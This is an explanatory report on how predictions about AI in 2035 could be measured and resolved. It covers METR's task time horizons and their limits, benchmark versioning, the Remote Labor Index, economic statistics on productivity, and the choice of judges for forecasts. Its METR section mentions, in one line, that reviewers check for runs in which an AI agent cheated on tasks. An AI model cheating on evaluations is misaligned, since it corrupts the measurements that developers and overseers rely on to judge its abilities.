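Usually the optimising is less blatant, because companies train models for skills that customers pay for and the tests happen to measure the same skills. *How to game the METR plot* argues that this affects METR's results. Most of the tasks in the range that mattered for the best models were machine-learning work and cybersecurity contests, and OpenAI has openly targeted those skills in its Codex coding models. That range had only 14 tasks, so one or two extra successes would have raised a model's result significantly. The improvement would be real, but it would be weak evidence of ability in other kinds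 of work.

Finally, a new version of a test can change its scale. METR's test is the clearest example, but its scale needs some explanation first.

### METR's task time horizon

The *task time horizon* is the length of the tasks that an AI completes at a given success rate, measured by how long they take a person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the calculation:

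1. Skilled contractors attempt most of the tasks. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives very slow attempts less weight than an ordinary average would. For the other tasks it uses estimates.
2. An AI agent attempts each task six times, and reviewers check for runs in which it cheated.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time.
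4. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance is one half. METR also gives an 80% horizon.

The curve gives the chance of success as p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k), where t is the time the task takes a human, h is the 50% horizon and k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. These figures imply that k is about 0.6, so the model's predicted success is about 40% on a 24-hour task, compared with 50% on a 12-hour task. Because the curve is so shallow, a few lucky results on long tasks can move the horizon by many hours.

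METR acknowledges several limits to its time-horizon measure. A 12-hour horizon refers to the time people need for a task, not the time an agent spends working alone, which is usually several times shorter. Nearly all the tasks are in software, machine learning or cybersecurity, and METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude. The human times come from people new to the project, who are slower than the staff who normally do such work. Unlike most jobs, the tasks also have clear goals that a program can check.

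AI models do much worse on less tidy work. METR's original study rated its tasks for "messiness", and Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares METR-based horizon estimates with OpenAI's and Google's published data on their own internal work. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. The comparison is rough because Naam inferred the horizons from an index of other tests, and some of the internal tasks may have been impossible.

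A fixed 33-fold gap would matter less for 2035 than it seems to, because horizons grow that much in under two years at METR's recent rate. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly than METR's trend between June and October. If that continues, the gap will widen every year.

### A new version and a different trend

On 29 January 2026 METR replaced its original set of 170 tasks with a set of 228. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the estimated horizons of the same models changed, falling by 35% and 57% for two versions of GPT-4 and rising by 55% for GPT-5. These changes made the trend steeper, and the doubling time for horizons since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

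Over ten years, a doubling time of 165 days gives about 22 doublings and one of 131 days gives about 28, so the two projections would end more than 50 times apart. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty, and it prefers the new set. Anyone who wrote a 2035 question using the old scale would still have to decide which set counts.

Reanalysing the same tasks changes the trend less. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but that is only about five months of growth at the new rate. The doubling time could still be biased if stronger contractors attempted the harder tasks, because those tasks would then look shorter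 than they should. METR hasn't published the data needed to check this.

Equal proportional increases in the horizon also aren't equally difficult. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. GPT-4's horizon was about 3.5 minutes in 2023, and Claude Sonnet 3.7's reached an hour in early 2025. A trend line through those years probably includes some easy progress that won't be repeated.

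### Can METR still measure the newest models?

By early 2026 the best models could reliably do all but about a dozen of METR's tasks, according to *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026). With so few failures, METR had little data for estimating the upper limit of a model's ability. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from about 5 hours to more than 60. David Rein of METR called the measurement "extremely noisy", according to the newsletter Understanding AI. Cotra (2026) also warned against taking the 12-hour figure literally in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Cotra's January forecast for the end of the year already looked too low by March.

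The data on how long people take is also weak for tasks of this length. METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 long tasks and estimated the rest. In May 2026 it added a notice to its website that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

In November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Its full title includes the words "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), progress on some capabilities is still exponential, but models are weaker at tasks that require judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful, although METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar"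 at this kind of task, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Matt Putz, one of the researchers, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

METR can still follow the newest models on well-defined software work, but it has to estimate how long humans would take on more of the tasks. A commenter on *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR* expects that many of METR's future measures won't use human hours. METR might then be able to tell how much AI speeds up research without knowing whether a model's time horizon exceeds 200 hours. A question about whether AI will pass that threshold by 2035 could become impossible to resolve, however good the AI is.

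### Costa's audit of the evidence

In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) set out to forecast AI milestones from public data but audited the data instead. The audit covers 62 selected AI systems and uses evidence up to 12 August 2026.

Only seven of the 62 systems have both a METR horizon and an estimate of the computing power used to train them. Forecasters often want to relate the two to estimate future ability from expected spending on chips. A projection to 2035 based on that relationship would rest on seven systems, none of them a closed model released in 2026. Seven systems are also too few to separate the effect of computing power from that of better algorithms, which improved over the same years, so nobody can tell from these data how much progress would slow if chips became scarce in 2030. Plotting ability against the date avoids the need for the missing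 figures, but it assumes that everything behind past progress will keep growing at the same pace.

The sample has 35 open-weight models, which anyone can download, and none has a METR horizon. This probably overstates the gap, because METR's log shows that it measured several open-weight models in 2025, including DeepSeek-V3, but Costa used only the newer version of the scale.

Costa also found that 52 of the 71 substantive measurements, or 73%, came from METR's programme. This makes a trend line look more certain than it is. If METR's tasks suit AI unusually well, all 52 results are too high, and adding more of them narrows the line's error band without correcting the mistake. The percentage depends on which measurements Costa chose to include, so it doesn't describe AI testing as a whole. But forecasters extrapolate METR's results more than any others.

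Forecasters need to convert scores from the old version of METR's test before joining them to scores from the new one. Costa compared the scores of seven systems tested on both versions. On a logarithmic scale, where equal steps are equal multiples, the slope would be 1 if the new version had multiplied every horizon by the same amount. The measured slope was 1.206, so one doubling on the old scale is about 1.2 doublings on the new one. Joining the scores without a conversion would put a bend in the line that has nothing to do with AI, and the error would grow all the way to 2035. Dividing the old doubling time of 165 days by 1.206 gives 137 days, close to the 131 that METR found.

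With so few systems, the slope is uncertain (95% confidence interval 1.02 to 1.39). Costa concludes only that forecasters who give a date must specify which version of which test they mean and how the versions connect.

### Tests designed to last

A *held-out test* keeps its items secret from developers. Sarma and colleagues also suggest adding new questions every month or generating them as the test runs. About 15% of METR's tasks are public, and METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) found that leaving them out cut the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 by 40%. Leaks may explain this, or the public tasks may have suited the model. Secrecy is hard to maintain for nine years, since testers usually have to send every question to a computer that someone else runs. Secrecy also doesn't prevent AI systems from reaching the maximum score, after which the test can't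 measure further progress.

Adding new items to a test brings back the problem of scale, so its versions need *linking*. Exam boards do this by repeating some questions from one year's paper in the next, or by giving both papers to the same candidates. For AI, testers can run the same models on both versions. Costa estimates that reliably detecting a slope 10% away from 1 on METR's scale would take about 31 shared systems. Old models also become unavailable, which is one reason METR re-tested only 14 of the 33 it had measured before. Costa therefore recommends a permanent panel of open-weight models, which anyone can store and run again.

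Small errors in linking one version of a test to the next can compound. A test revised every year would need nine links by 2035. If each link stretched the scale by 10% and nobody corrected for it, the number of doublings would appear 2.4 times as large as it really was.

Real paid work is a more direct measure. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on freelance projects that clients paid for, and measures how often the result is at least as good as the human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), the best agent scored 2.5%. By November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 41.3% at high effort, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%.

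The index's score rose sixteenfold in 13 months, and it can't even triple from there without passing 100%. If the organisers add new projects, the score might fall while AI improves, because by 2035 people may pay human freelancers only for work that AI still does badly. If the projects stay the same, scores will remain comparable over time, but they will measure how well AI does freelance work from the mid-2020s.

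Tests on real work can also reveal differences that ordinary benchmarks miss. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Fable 5.2 averaged 17 points more than GPT-6.2 Astra, although the two score almost the same on Epoch's benchmark index.

Demis Hassabis has proposed a test that would depend much less on the state of the world in 2035. Developers would train a model only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915. The answer is known and won't change, and the model couldn't have memorized it from texts written before the theory existed. But later knowledge is hard to keep out. A scanned book from 1905 may have a modern introduction, and researchers who know the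 answer can reveal it through their questions.

Either result would need careful interpretation. By 1911 Einstein had argued that gravity bends light, and astronomers had known for decades that Mercury's orbit didn't fit Newton's theory, so the model would start with some strong clues. It would also have far less text to learn from than a modern model, and might fail for that reason alone.

The table compares what success on each test in 2035 would and wouldn't establish.

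| Test | Would establish | Would not establish |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out test | AI can solve unseen problems of the kind tested | Ability at other kinds of work, or how far AI is above the ceiling |
| Linked versions | How much better AI is than particular 2026 models, on one scale | That the scale still measures something people care about |
| Remote Labor Index, with its original projects | AI can complete most of those projects to a professional standard | That AI can do whole jobs, or that firms use it for them |
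| 1911 test | AI can make a major theoretical discovery from earlier knowledge | Equal ability in other sciences or in practical work |

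## Why economic transformation shows up late in the statistics

Hassabis claims that AI will change the world ten times as much as the Industrial Revolution did. This is a claim about society, so tests of AI ability can't settle it, and the usual evidence is economic. *Gross domestic product* (GDP) is the market value of the final goods and services a country produces in a year. *Labour productivity* is output per hour worked. Growth in *total factor productivity* (TFP) is the output growth that remains after subtracting the contributions of extra labour and capital (machines, buildings and software).

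Government agencies have published economic statistics for decades and will presumably still publish them in 2035, an advantage few AI tests have. But these statistics can look ordinary for a long time after a new technology arrives.

### Growth rates that would count as transformation

Output that grows by a fraction g each year doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years. At 2% growth, that takes 35 years. Some forecasters define transformative AI as a tenfold acceleration in world economic growth, from about 3% a year to 30%, which would double output in 2.6 years. Between 2026 and 2035, 2% growth would raise output by about 20%, while 30% growth would make it more than ten times as large, a change people would notice without economic analysis.

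Intermediate cases are harder to judge. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, models an "extreme" scenario in which AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. In this scenario, US growth reaches 15% a year, fast enough to double output in five years, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. Growth would still be well short of the 30% threshold.

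Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed a test of how suddenly growth accelerates. In a "slow takeoff", world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. A four-year doubling requires growth of about 19% a year. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, looked for historical cases in which output doubled over some period without first doubling over one four times as long. It found them only before 3000 BC, so industrialisation was a slow takeoff by this standard.

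Slow takeoffs can still be abrupt. The post *A slow takeoff might still look fast* describes a scenario in which AI output adds to human output and triples every year. If human output grows by 2% a year, total growth in successive years is about 3%, 5%, 10%, 23%, 52% and 101%. This passes Christiano's test for a slow takeoff, because output slightly more than doubles in the four years before the final year. If 2035 were the second year in that series, the official growth figure would be 5%, which the United States exceeded in 2021 while recovering from the pandemic. Output would then double within three years.

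### Steam and electricity

The Industrial Revolution would not have met most of these definitions. In 1962 the economic historians Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole estimated that British output grew quickly in the early nineteenth century. Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley later showed, about 150 years after the period, that growth had been much slower. Deane and Cole had overestimated it partly because they used an unsuitable price index. Crafts (2019), in *The Sources of British Economic Growth since the Industrial Revolution*, puts TFP growth between 1801 and 1830 at 0.19% a year, compared with the older estimate of 1.3%. Over 30 years, the newer rate gives a total gain of 6% and the older one gives 47%.

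The new technology of the Industrial Revolution was dramatic, but it affected only a small part of the economy. An industry that makes up 2% of output and grows by 10% a year adds 0.2 percentage points to national growth. Crafts estimates that steam power added no more than 0.014 percentage points a year to British productivity growth between 1760 and 1830. His later figures, summarised by the think tank ITIF (2020), put labour productivity growth at less than 0.4% a year from 1770 to 1830 and only about 0.8% a year by 1860.

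These revisions also change what "10 times faster" than the Industrial Revolution means. Ten times the old estimate of TFP growth is 13% a year, which would be extraordinary, while ten times the new estimate is 1.9%, which would be very good.

Electricity also took decades to raise productivity, for reasons the economic historian Paul David explained in 1990. Thomas Edison opened his first commercial power stations in 1882, but in 1899 electric motors still provided less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. They reached half roughly two decades later. Many early adopters replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the old shafts and belts, so they gained little. The larger gains came when firms gave each machine its own motor and built single-storey factories around the flow of work. Manufacturing productivity then rose quickly in the 1920s, about 40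 years after the first power stations opened. Forty years from the release of ChatGPT would be 2062, though one precedent is not enough to predict when AI will have a similar effect.

### The productivity J-curve

Reorganising a business also distorts measured productivity, which first dips and then climbs. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call this pattern the *productivity J-curve*.

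Suppose 100 workers produce 100 units of output. Their firm assigns ten of them to redesign its processes around AI, and output falls to 90. The redesigned process is a valuable asset, but statisticians mostly don't count it as output, so measured productivity falls by 10%. When the ten go back to production, the same 100 workers produce 120 units. Measured productivity has risen by 33% from its low point, although the real improvement since the start is 20%. The statistics therefore understated productivity during the investment and overstated its growth afterwards.

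In February 2026 Brynjolfsson argued that the US economy was entering the "harvest phase" of the J-curve, after productivity growth roughly doubled in 2025 (Ma, 2026, *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*). He may well be right, but the J-curve makes AI's effect hard to test because it is consistent with both weak productivity, in the investment phase, and strong productivity, in the harvest phase. A forecaster who relies on it should give a year by which the harvest phase must begin, and ideally an independent measure of how much firms have spent on reorganising.

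### Revisions and what GDP leaves out

Official figures also change after publication. On 8 December 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) raised its estimate of US productivity growth in the third quarter from 3.6% to 4.9%, a month after the first estimate. These are annualised rates, which show what growth would be if the quarter's pace continued for a year, so they make small revisions look larger. Within the quarter itself, the estimated rise in output per hour went from about 0.9% to 1.2%. The estimate for growth over the whole year rose from 2.1% to 2.4%.

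Long-run averages are steadier, but they also get revised. In March 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics cut its estimates of hours worked in 2024 and 2025, which raised average productivity growth since late 2019 from 2.0% to 2.2% a year. Changes in method can cause larger revisions. Crafts describes how British statisticians, decades later, raised GDP growth for 1948 to 1973 by about 0.3 points a year by using a different price index, and by another 0.15 points by counting research and development as investment. Over the 25 years, the two changes together raise GDP in 1973 relative to 1948 by about 12%.

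GDP also largely leaves out things people get for free. If a client used to pay a lawyer $500 for a letter and now gets one free from a chatbot, measured spending on legal services falls by $500, even though the client still has a letter. GDP recovers only when the client spends the money on something else. *Now you see it, now you don't* (Khanna, 2026) reports that the Nobel laureate Michael Spence thinks AI could be the biggest economic transformation in history and yet barely appear in the statistics. If so, GDP can't refute his prediction, and anyone who predicts such a transformation needs to name another measure in advance.

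### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

The economist William Nordhaus, another Nobel laureate, looked for earlier signs. Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, defines the singularity as the time when economic growth passes 20% a year, almost the same pace as Christiano's four-year doubling. (A journal published the final version in 2021.) In his model, the economy combines labour with *information capital*, meaning computers and software, and

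growth of output = α × (growth of effective information capital) + (1 − α) × (growth of labour),

where "effective" includes improvements in quality and α is capital's weight in production. In a competitive economy, α equals capital's share of income.

The outcome then depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how readily firms replace labour with capital as capital gets cheaper. If it is above 1, capital's share of income, α, rises towards 1. The economy then consists mostly of computers producing more computers, and growth keeps accelerating. If it is below 1, α shrinks, and scarce labour limits growth however good the computers get. Nordhaus simulated an elasticity of 1.25 with technology improving by 10% a year, and growth exceeded the range of his chart after about 70 years. Wages also rose steeply, even as workers' share of income shrank.

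Nordhaus derived five tests from this model and added a sixth to detect gains that the statistics miss. Brynjolfsson and colleagues now update three of the six every month in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity*.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | Nordhaus's result, on data to about 2015 | Stanford's rating, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of substitution between capital and labour above 1 | Ambiguous; about 1 | Dropped as too hard to measure |
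| Productivity growth rising | Negative; TFP growth was 1.0% a year in 2000–2014, far below its 1950s peak | Neutral |
| Capital's share of income rising | Positive, but 80% is due only around 2100 | Strong evidence |
| Ratio of capital to output rising ever faster | Negative | Dropped because the expected direction is unclear |
| Information capital a rising share of all capital | Positive, but more than a century away | Mild on two measures, strong on one |
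| Hidden gains from IT, visible as faster productivity growth in other industries | Negative | Dropped for now as too hard to measure |

The 80% in the table is the capital share at which growth passed 20% a year in Nordhaus's simulation. He got his dates by extending past trends, and the newest data hardly change them. The Bureau of Labor Statistics put labour's share of business output at 52.7% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since its series began in 1947. That leaves roughly 47.3% for capital, which would reach 80% in about 2096 at Nordhaus's rate of 0.47 percentage points a year.

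But people who expect a singularity would also predict a slow trend before a threshold. Other models produce fast growth much sooner. In the extreme scenario from Korinek and colleagues, growth reaches 15% while workers still receive 45% of income.

Stanford's tracker has 12 indicators, including real interest rates, which tend to rise when people expect fast growth, and energy use. In July 2026 it rated two indicators as strong evidence of transformation, four as mild evidence and six as neutral, and concluded that there was "no decisive evidence" overall. Output growth, labour productivity and total factor productivity were among the neutral indicators.

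The strong ratings are weaker evidence than the label suggests. The researchers compare each indicator with simulations that hold its trend flat after 2010, and rate it strong if it exceeds 95% of the simulated values. Capital's share of income is rated strong because it kept rising, although the rise has not accelerated recently. A mild rating requires exceeding only 80% of the simulated values, so about two of the 12 indicators would be rated mild or strong by chance even if nothing had changed. Six were, though several of them measure closely related things.

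The two sets of tests also conflict over the ratio of capital to output. Nordhaus treats a rise as a sign of the singularity, while the Stanford researchers expect the ratio to fall eventually, because each unit of capital would produce more. The ratio is of little use for checking a forecast if economists can't agree on which direction counts as evidence.

### Ten-year forecasts side by side

Most economists who forecast AI's effects expect growth far below 20%. In 2024, Daron Acemoglu made one of the lowest forecasts. He estimated that within ten years AI would profitably affect about 4.6% of the work in the economy and cut the cost of that work by about 14%. Multiplying the two gives a gain of 0.66% in total factor productivity (TFP) over the decade, or about 0.07 percentage points a year. Most of the disagreement is about the inputs. If AI affected 40% of work and cut its cost by 30%,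 the same multiplication would give 12%, or more than one percentage point a year.

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) collects several other estimates. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a forecasting group at the University of Pennsylvania, projects that AI will make productivity and GDP 1.5% higher by 2035, or about 0.15 percentage points a year. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, estimates that AI will add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth over ten years in the countries most exposed to it.

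Banks and consultancies have published higher figures. In 2023 Goldman Sachs estimated that generative AI could add about 1.5 points a year to US labour productivity growth, and McKinsey put the technology's worldwide effect at 0.1 to 0.6 points a year through 2040. The Goldman figure applies to the ten years after widespread adoption, so, like Amodei's prediction of a compressed century of biology, it has no fixed deadline.

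Karger and colleagues also ran their own survey between October 2025 and February 2026. The final sample had 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Respondents gave forecasts for 2030 and 2050, first without assuming a scenario and then assuming slow, moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can handle half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all five-day jobs, and in the rapid one, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. The scenarios describe what AI can do as cheaply and reliably as people, regardless of how widely it is used.

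On average, the economists gave the slow scenario a 39% chance, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%. The table gives each group's median forecasts for annual US GDP growth and for the labour force participation rate, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one. That rate was about 62% in early 2026.

| Group | GDP growth, 2025–29 | If progress is rapid | GDP growth, 2045–49 | If progress is rapid | Participation, 2050 | If progress is rapid |
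|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% | 58.2% | 54.6% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% | 60.0% | 57.7% |

Even if AI surpasses people at most tasks by 2030, the median economist expects growth close to the post-war boom's average of about 4%. The reason economists gave most often was that new technology spreads slowly, as electricity, cars and personal computers did.

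The medians leave out a lot of uncertainty, however. Combining the economists' individual forecasts for the rapid scenario gives about a one in seven chance that participation falls below 45% by 2050. The sample is also small and self-selected. Only 147 of the 4,866 experts contacted finished the survey, which took eight hours on average. But weighting the economists to match those invited made little difference to most results.

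Nobody in 2035 will be able to measure how the economy would have grown without AI, so checking these forecasts means comparing 2035 with the past, and the result depends on which period is chosen. US labour productivity grew by 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019 but has grown by 2.2% a year since 1947. The difference of 0.7 percentage points is ten times the effect on annual growth that Acemoglu estimates for AI.

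The next table gives rough answers. For the labour productivity forecasts, it adds the predicted effect to both normal rates and allows 0.45 points for revisions, the size of the revision to Britain's post-war growth. For Acemoglu's forecast, it starts from recent TFP growth of about 1% a year. For the survey, it uses the middle 80% of the economists' combined forecast for 2030, because the researchers didn't ask about 2035. Productivity figures are averages for 2025 to 2035, and GDP figures for the five years to 2035.

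| Forecast | Predicted effect, points a year | Official US figure that would contradict it | Larger than normal revisions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.07 | TFP growth above 1.5% | No |
| Penn Wharton | 0.15 | Labour productivity growth above 2.8% | No |
| McKinsey | 0.1–0.6 | Labour productivity growth below 1.1% or above 3.3% | Only near the top of the range |
| OECD | 0.4–1.3 | Labour productivity growth below 1.4% or above 4.0% | Yes, except near the bottom |
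| Goldman Sachs | 1.5 | Labour productivity growth below 2.5% or above 4.2%, if adoption was widespread by 2025 | Yes |
| Karger and colleagues, economists overall | About 0.5 above typical official forecasts | GDP growth below 0.7% or above 4.6% | Barely |
| Karger and colleagues, economists if progress is rapid | About 0.8 above their overall forecast | GDP growth below 1.2% or above 6.4%, if rapid progress happened | Yes |

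If labour productivity grew by 2.7% a year until 2035, Penn Wharton, McKinsey, the OECD and Goldman Sachs could all claim they were right. Growth of 15% or 30% would prove every forecast in the table wrong.

### Why both sides can claim the 2026 data

People who think AI is already raising productivity can cite several figures. Productivity grew 4.9% in the third quarter of 2026, the strongest growth in six years, as Marketplace reported in *Worker productivity is rising, but compensation hasn't kept up* (2026). Output rose while hours worked stayed flat, which is the pattern automation should produce. Since late 2019 productivity has grown by 2.3% a year, up from 1.5% in the previous business cycle. Batten, in *U.S. Productivity Jumped in Q3; Unit Labor Costs Fell*, found growth of 2.7% a year from the start of 2023 to the third quarter of 2025.

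Sceptics can cite the same Bureau of Labor Statistics release. A rate of 2.3% is hardly different from the 2.2% average since 1947, and manufacturing productivity fell slightly over the past year. The last quarter with faster growth was in 2020, before ChatGPT existed and while the pandemic was distorting output and hours. Batten's starting point also raises the 2.7% figure, because the count begins when growth started to accelerate.

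Adoption data are just as ambiguous. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* cites an estimate that 41% of American workers used generative AI at work in November 2025, up from 31% a year earlier. But only about 13% of working-age adults used it daily, so large economy-wide gains would have to come from a fairly small group of heavy users.

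Some of the growth may also come from building AI rather than using it. The five largest US technology firms spent $380 billion on capital investment in 2025, and forecasters expected about twice as much in 2026, according to Wachter and Wachter, in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*. A new data centre counts towards GDP when a company builds it, whether or not anyone later does anything useful with it. (Imported chips don't, because GDP subtracts imports.)

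The evidence on jobs is also mixed. In August 2026 the Stanford Digital Economy Lab reported that the employment gap for young workers in the jobs most exposed to AI had widened to 19%, from 13% in an earlier version of the study, but it found no widespread displacement. Karger and colleagues describe a Danish study that found a similar decline among young workers but no strong link to whether their employers had adopted generative AI, so something else may explain part of the decline. They also cite evidence that wages in highly exposed sectors have not fallen.

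National totals probably can't show whether AI has transformed the economy. Comparing similar firms that adopted AI at different times would be more informative, but early adopters are often better run anyway, so AI may not be the reason they do better.

### Could AI speed up its own adoption?

The best reason to doubt that the historical pattern will repeat is that AI might do the work that caused the earlier delays. The dip in the J-curve comes from redesigning processes, writing software and retraining staff, much of which is cognitive work. An AI that could do this work cheaply would make the dip shallower and shorter.

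Nordhaus makes a version of this argument, despite his negative results. Steam and electricity multiplied what workers could do, he writes, whereas the singularity would replace human intelligence. Output per pilot doubles when an airline goes from two pilots per plane to one, but it has no limit when the airline goes from one to none. His estimate that the elasticity of substitution is close to 1 comes from decades in which machines always needed people to direct them, so it may be a poor guide to machines that work without direction.

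The main counterargument is that much of the economy is physical. The economists in the survey pointed to shortages of energy and chips and to the time needed to build data centres. Some services also depend on a licence or on customers who want to deal with a person. If such inputs are hard to replace, the elasticity stays below 1 for the economy as a whole, and they limit how fast it can grow. Karger and colleagues cite Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who take explosive growth seriously but give it roughly even odds by 2100 if developers build AI that can broadly substitute for human labour.

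This dispute matters more to long-run economic forecasts than the usual one about how fast AI will improve. Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed about the economy in 2050 mostly because they had different views about how very capable AI would affect it, and less because they disagreed about whether such AI would arrive.

Software, accounting and legal research should provide an early test of whether AI can speed up its own adoption, because firms in those fields need few new buildings or machines to use it. If it can, output per hour should rise there years before it does in construction or nursing. If output per hour in those fields were still growing at its usual rate several years after AI could do most of their work, the comparison with electricity would look much stronger.

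## Who decides whether a prediction came true

Government agencies publish productivity figures, but none decides whether AGI exists or whether AI has made a great discovery. The resolution criteria for such predictions therefore have to name a judge, and different judges may give different answers.

### People as judges

The simplest judge is one well-known person. A 2022 forecasting tournament asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote *Superintelligence*, would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Bostrom has thought about the subject for decades and can weigh evidence that no question writer foresaw. But forecasters then have to predict Bostrom's behavior as well as AI's progress. He might use an unusually strict definition or lose interest in the term, and if he says nothing, that counts the same as a denial. A question writer can reduce these risks by arranging to ask him on a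 fixed date and by naming a substitute.

Using several judges makes the result depend less on one person's habits. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Forecasting Research Institute will resolve the questions it puts to its LEAP panel. For the share of taxi trips taken in self-driving cars, the institute will first look for credible reports. If it finds none, it will consult at least three industry experts from outside the panel, so that nobody judges their own forecast. The result could still depend on which experts the institute chooses.

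The best-known AGI panel was part of a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft. Originally, OpenAI's board was supposed to decide when the company had reached AGI, a decision that would have limited Microsoft's rights to later technology. In October 2025 the two companies agreed that an independent expert panel would have to verify any such declaration, and that OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until the panel did so. In April 2026 they changed the terms again. The payments, now subject to a total cap, run until 2030 regardless of how good OpenAI's technology gets.

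That panel was of little use to outside forecasters. It would act only after OpenAI declared AGI, so the absence of a verdict would not indicate how far the technology had advanced. The companies' October announcement also did not name the panel's members or define AGI.

The platform's staff decide the outcome of most forecasting questions. They are quick and remember how they settled similar cases, but even routine questions can require a lot of judgment. One LEAP question is about what share of new drug sales will come from drugs that AI discovered. For each drug, the institute's staff will check whether the developer reports a significant use of AI, and five experts will decide if the staff can't. Companies may mention AI to impress investors, and one panellist asked whether statistical methods that long predate chatbots count as AI.

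Some platforms let users decide whether a prediction came true. The betting site Polymarket refers disputes to a vote by holders of a particular cryptocurrency, who can also hold bets on the outcome. In July 2025, they ruled that Ukraine's president had not worn a suit, although several news outlets had called his outfit one. Traders had bet more than $200 million on the question.

### An AI judge chosen in advance

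Another option is to choose an AI model now and have it judge the evidence in 2035. The question writer would also fix its instructions and the sources it may consult, and store everything so that anyone could rerun the judgment. The writer would need a downloadable model, because companies eventually withdraw the models they host. A model frozen in 2026 would at least apply 2026 ideas of what counts as impressive, which no human judge in 2035 could do reliably.

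Bosse and colleagues built a system that wrote forecasting questions and resolved them with an estimated accuracy of about 95%. That is good enough for comparing forecasters over hundreds of questions, but a one in twenty chance of error is uncomfortable when the only question is whether superintelligence exists. Their questions also came due within about three months, whereas a model kept unchanged until 2035 would have to interpret inventions and institutions that didn't exist when its training ended.

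If anyone can download the model that judges a prediction, a company could try a thousand versions of its announcement on a copy and publish the one that gets a "yes". Sealing the model's instructions until 2035 would make this harder.

Zhang and colleagues propose using automated judgments for long-range claims, but labelling them as provisional and keeping them separate from verified facts. This seems sensible, because anyone who later used the record to measure forecasters' accuracy would otherwise be treating mistaken judgments as facts.

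### The Millennium Prize question

The Clay Mathematics Institute, a private foundation, offers $1 million for a solution to each of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. By 2025, mathematicians had solved only one, the Poincaré conjecture. In August and September of that year, LEAP panellists forecast whether AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics" by the end of 2027, 2030 and 2040.

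The answer is "yes" only if there are credible reports from the Clay Institute that a solution has been found by AI, or by people who testify that AI helped them substantially. Help is substantial if most of a panel of five mathematicians in the relevant field agree that the AI-assisted part is "original, important, and likely could not have been produced without the AI".

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), the median expert gave a 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. For 2040, a quarter of the experts gave less than about 30% and another quarter gave more than 81%. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also co-wrote the LEAP study, gave 2%, 40% and 80% for the same years.

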